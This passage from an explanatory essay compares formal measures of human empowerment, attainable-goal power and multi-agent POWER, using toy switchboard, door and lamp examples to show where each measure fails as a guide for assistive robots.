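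Agreement with goal attainment was weaker. The floor rises with attainment, so both rank states in the same order. The rank correlation between the floor and empowerment was 0.58, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The state with the highest floor also had the most goal revelation in 41.8 per cent of environments.

The simulation favours agreement because every outcome is a goal and no interface is scrambled. It shows that empowerment can be a reasonable guide when everything a person can influence might matter to them, but not how often that condition holds.

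### Measuring power by attainable goals

The attainment measure in this chain is Heitzig and Potham's measure of power, which raises the chance of reaching each goal to the exponent ζ, sums the results, and takes log₂ of the sum. With the doors open, the person has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of power, however many switches are on the wall. With the doors locked, the sum is zero, so the person's power is minus infinity. One of their axioms requires that adding an unreachable goal does not change the measure.

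Another axiom favours reliability. Suppose one person chooses between two certain outcomes, and another chooses between two coin tosses that lead to four different outcomes in all. Empowerment is 1 bit in both cases, because an observer can always tell from the outcome which option the person chose. With ζ = 2, the attainment measure gives log₂ 2 = 1 bit for the certain outcomes but log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 for the coin tosses.

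Power and empowerment are both measured in bits, but the two amounts aren't interchangeable. A person using the lamp that reverses one command in ten has a 90 per cent chance of getting it on and the same chance of getting it off. With ζ = 1, this gives log₂ 1.8 = 0.85 bits of power, more than the 0.53 bits of empowerment. Heitzig and Potham prove that, for a single step, power is never less than empowerment if ζ = 1, every outcome is a goal and the person always chooses the best action. Only the floor calculated from power is sure to lie below empowerment.

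The measure allows for human mistakes, so it can also give a robot a reason to ask for confirmation. Suppose a person gives the wrong command one time in ten, and each step of delay reduces the value of success by 1 per cent. If the robot obeys at once, the discounted chance of success is 0.89. If it asks for one confirmation and starts again when the two answers differ, the discounted chance rises to 0.96. A second confirmation would lower it slightly. A robot that maximised empowerment would have no reason to ask, because capacity doesn't depend on how often people choose the wrong action.

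*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* reports a small test of an earlier version. A locked door separated a simulated person from a goal unknown to the robot. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. But every open cell counted as a possible goal, so opening the door also increased the number of places the person could reach, and an empowerment-maximising robot would have had the same reason to open it.

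### What a second agent can take away

If another agent controls the equipment, the bits a person loses may be a poor guide to the goals they lose. Suppose A has one step in a hub where both the doors and the switches work. A can enter one of four rooms, flip one of seven switches or do nothing, which makes 12 possible results. The following table shows what B can do to A:

| What B does | A's empowerment (bits) | Goals A can reach |
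|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.58 | 4 |
| Disconnects the switches | 2.32 | 4 |
| Locks the doors | 3.00 | 0 |
| Secretly changes which room each door leads to | 3.58 | 0 |

Disconnecting the switches reduces A's influence by 1.26 bits, but A can still achieve all the same goals. Locking the doors reduces it by only 0.58 bits but leaves A unable to achieve any of them. The last row assumes that no door still leads to the room on its sign and that A trusts the signs. A could recover from that by learning the new layout. Learning wouldn't help in the corridor, where B could keep A from the tile A wanted while A still had a full bit of influence.

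A capacity region can still set an upper limit on what two agents achieve. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove their chain for one person and leave the case of several people to later work, but the extension is short for a single step. Suppose A and B have independent goals and act without seeing each other's actions. Then A's goal revelation is at most I(A;R), and B's is at most I(B;R). Because the actions are independent, these two bounds add up to at most I(A,B;R), so the pair of goal revelations must lie inside the capacity region.

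On the staircase, suppose A and B each want the lamp on or off with equal probability, independently. The capacity region limits them to 1 bit in total. If they are equally successful, each gets at most half a bit, which limits each one's chance of success to 89 per cent. The true limit is 75 per cent, because half the time they want opposite things and only one of them can get their wish. They can reach this limit by taking turns controlling the lamp. Whoever controls it always gets their wish, and the other gets theirs half the time.

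If A and B always want the same thing, even the upper limit no longer applies. A can operate the lamp while B leaves its switch alone, and both get what they want every time. Each one's goal revelation is then 1 bit, even though B does nothing, and the pair (1, 1) lies outside the region. This is possible because the region limits only how well the two can pursue separate goals.

### POWER in games with several players

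An account of tradeoffs in terms of goals must therefore include how the agents' goals are related. In *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (2021), Jacob Stavrianos and Alex Turner, writing as midco and TurnTrout, did this with a measure called POWER. For a single agent, POWER is the best reward it could get, averaged over the goals it might have. For several agents, they calculated the best reward each agent could expect if the others' strategies stayed fixed.

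Their theorem is that in a constant-sum game, where the players' rewards always add up to the same total c, the players' POWER adds up to at least c, and to exactly c only at a Nash equilibrium. The proof is that each player's best possible expected reward is at least their actual expected reward, and the actual rewards add up to c. The two are equal for every player only if all of them are already making their best response.

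Suppose A scores a point if the staircase lamp ends up on, and B scores one if it ends up off. If both habitually leave their switches alone and the lamp is off, B wins already and A could win by flicking its switch, so each has a POWER of 1. These sum to 2, although only one point is available. If both choose between their switch positions with equal probability, each has a POWER of ½, and the sum is 1. Each agent's empowerment is 1 bit in the first case and zero in the second.

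In the comments on the post, Daniel Kokotajlo objected that total POWER is greater the worse everybody plays, and suggested measuring each player's share of the total instead. Turner replied that the result reflects a real effect, because better players leave fewer mistakes for others to exploit. Both points hold if the sum isn't treated as an amount the players can have at the same time, because each player's value, like a separately computed empowerment, assumes that the others won't change their behaviour.

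midco and TurnTrout take the theorem as a sign of "power-scarcity", a general tendency for one player's gain in POWER to come at another's expense. The theorem itself establishes less than that. In a two-player constant-sum game, every equilibrium gives the players the same expected rewards, so they can't exchange POWER by moving from one equilibrium to another. An exchange requires a change in the game, such as a new rule or a different starting position.

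They also suspected that if all players have identical rewards, total POWER equals the sum of each player's best case. This fails for some sets of strategies. If A and B both want the lamp on but each chooses at random with equal odds, neither can raise the chance above 50 per cent by changing strategy alone, although in the best case the lamp is certain to be on. A follow-up, *Game-theoretic Alignment in terms of Attainable Utility*, treats constant-sum games and games with identical rewards as limiting cases of a general link between scarcity and how much the players' goals agree. Most situations lie between these cases, where the link remains a conjecture.

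POWER also differs from the attainment measure, because it assumes that the agent finds the best action. The original three-step example shows how this affects the result. The last column assumes that the person trusts the signs on the doors:

| Situation | Empowerment (bits) | POWER, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal | Chance of reaching the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches work, doors locked | 9 | 0 | 0 |
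| Doors open | 3.70 | 1 | 1 |
| Doors open, but none leads where its sign says | 3.70 | 1 | 0 |

Both goal-based measures detect the useless board, but only the attainment measure detects the wrong signs. To do this, it uses a model of how the person behaves, and its result will be wrong if that model is wrong.

### When nobody knows the goals

Defenders of empowerment can reply that it is meant for cases in which nobody knows what the agent will want. Every measure based on goals needs a list of goals, and a bad list can be worse than none. For example, the assistant that considered two wrong goals sometimes put a block on the real one.

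*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* links empowerment to reward by assuming that possible goals are spread evenly over all states. This represents complete ignorance about goals, but it is a strong assumption on the switchboard. The person can be in the hub or one of four rooms, and the switches have 128 settings, so there are 640 states. Within three steps, the person can reach 64 of them with the switches connected and only five with the doors open. If each state were equally likely to be the goal, connecting the switches would be the better choice, and empowerment would rank the options correctly. But this treats every switch setting as something a person might want as much as a room.

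The share of goals that are about rooms also depends on how finely the designer describes the world. Adding another useless switch doubles the number of states and makes that share even smaller. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues argue that human goals are much coarser than such descriptions. People care whether a room is clean, for example, not where each speck of dust lies.

The original definition partly solves this problem, because it measures influence only on what the sensor detects. If the sensor detects only the person's location, the switchboard gives zero bits and the open doors still give 3.70. Choosing that sensor requires a judgement about what might matter to people, but a weaker one than a list of goals. This makes the solution reasonable for a robot that moves boxes out of someone's way, where most places the person could go might be worth reaching. It is much less convincing for software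 with thousands of settings that hardly anyone wants to change. This coarser sensor also wouldn't detect the wrong signs on the doors, since the person could still reach the same rooms. Detecting those requires some idea of what the person is trying to do.
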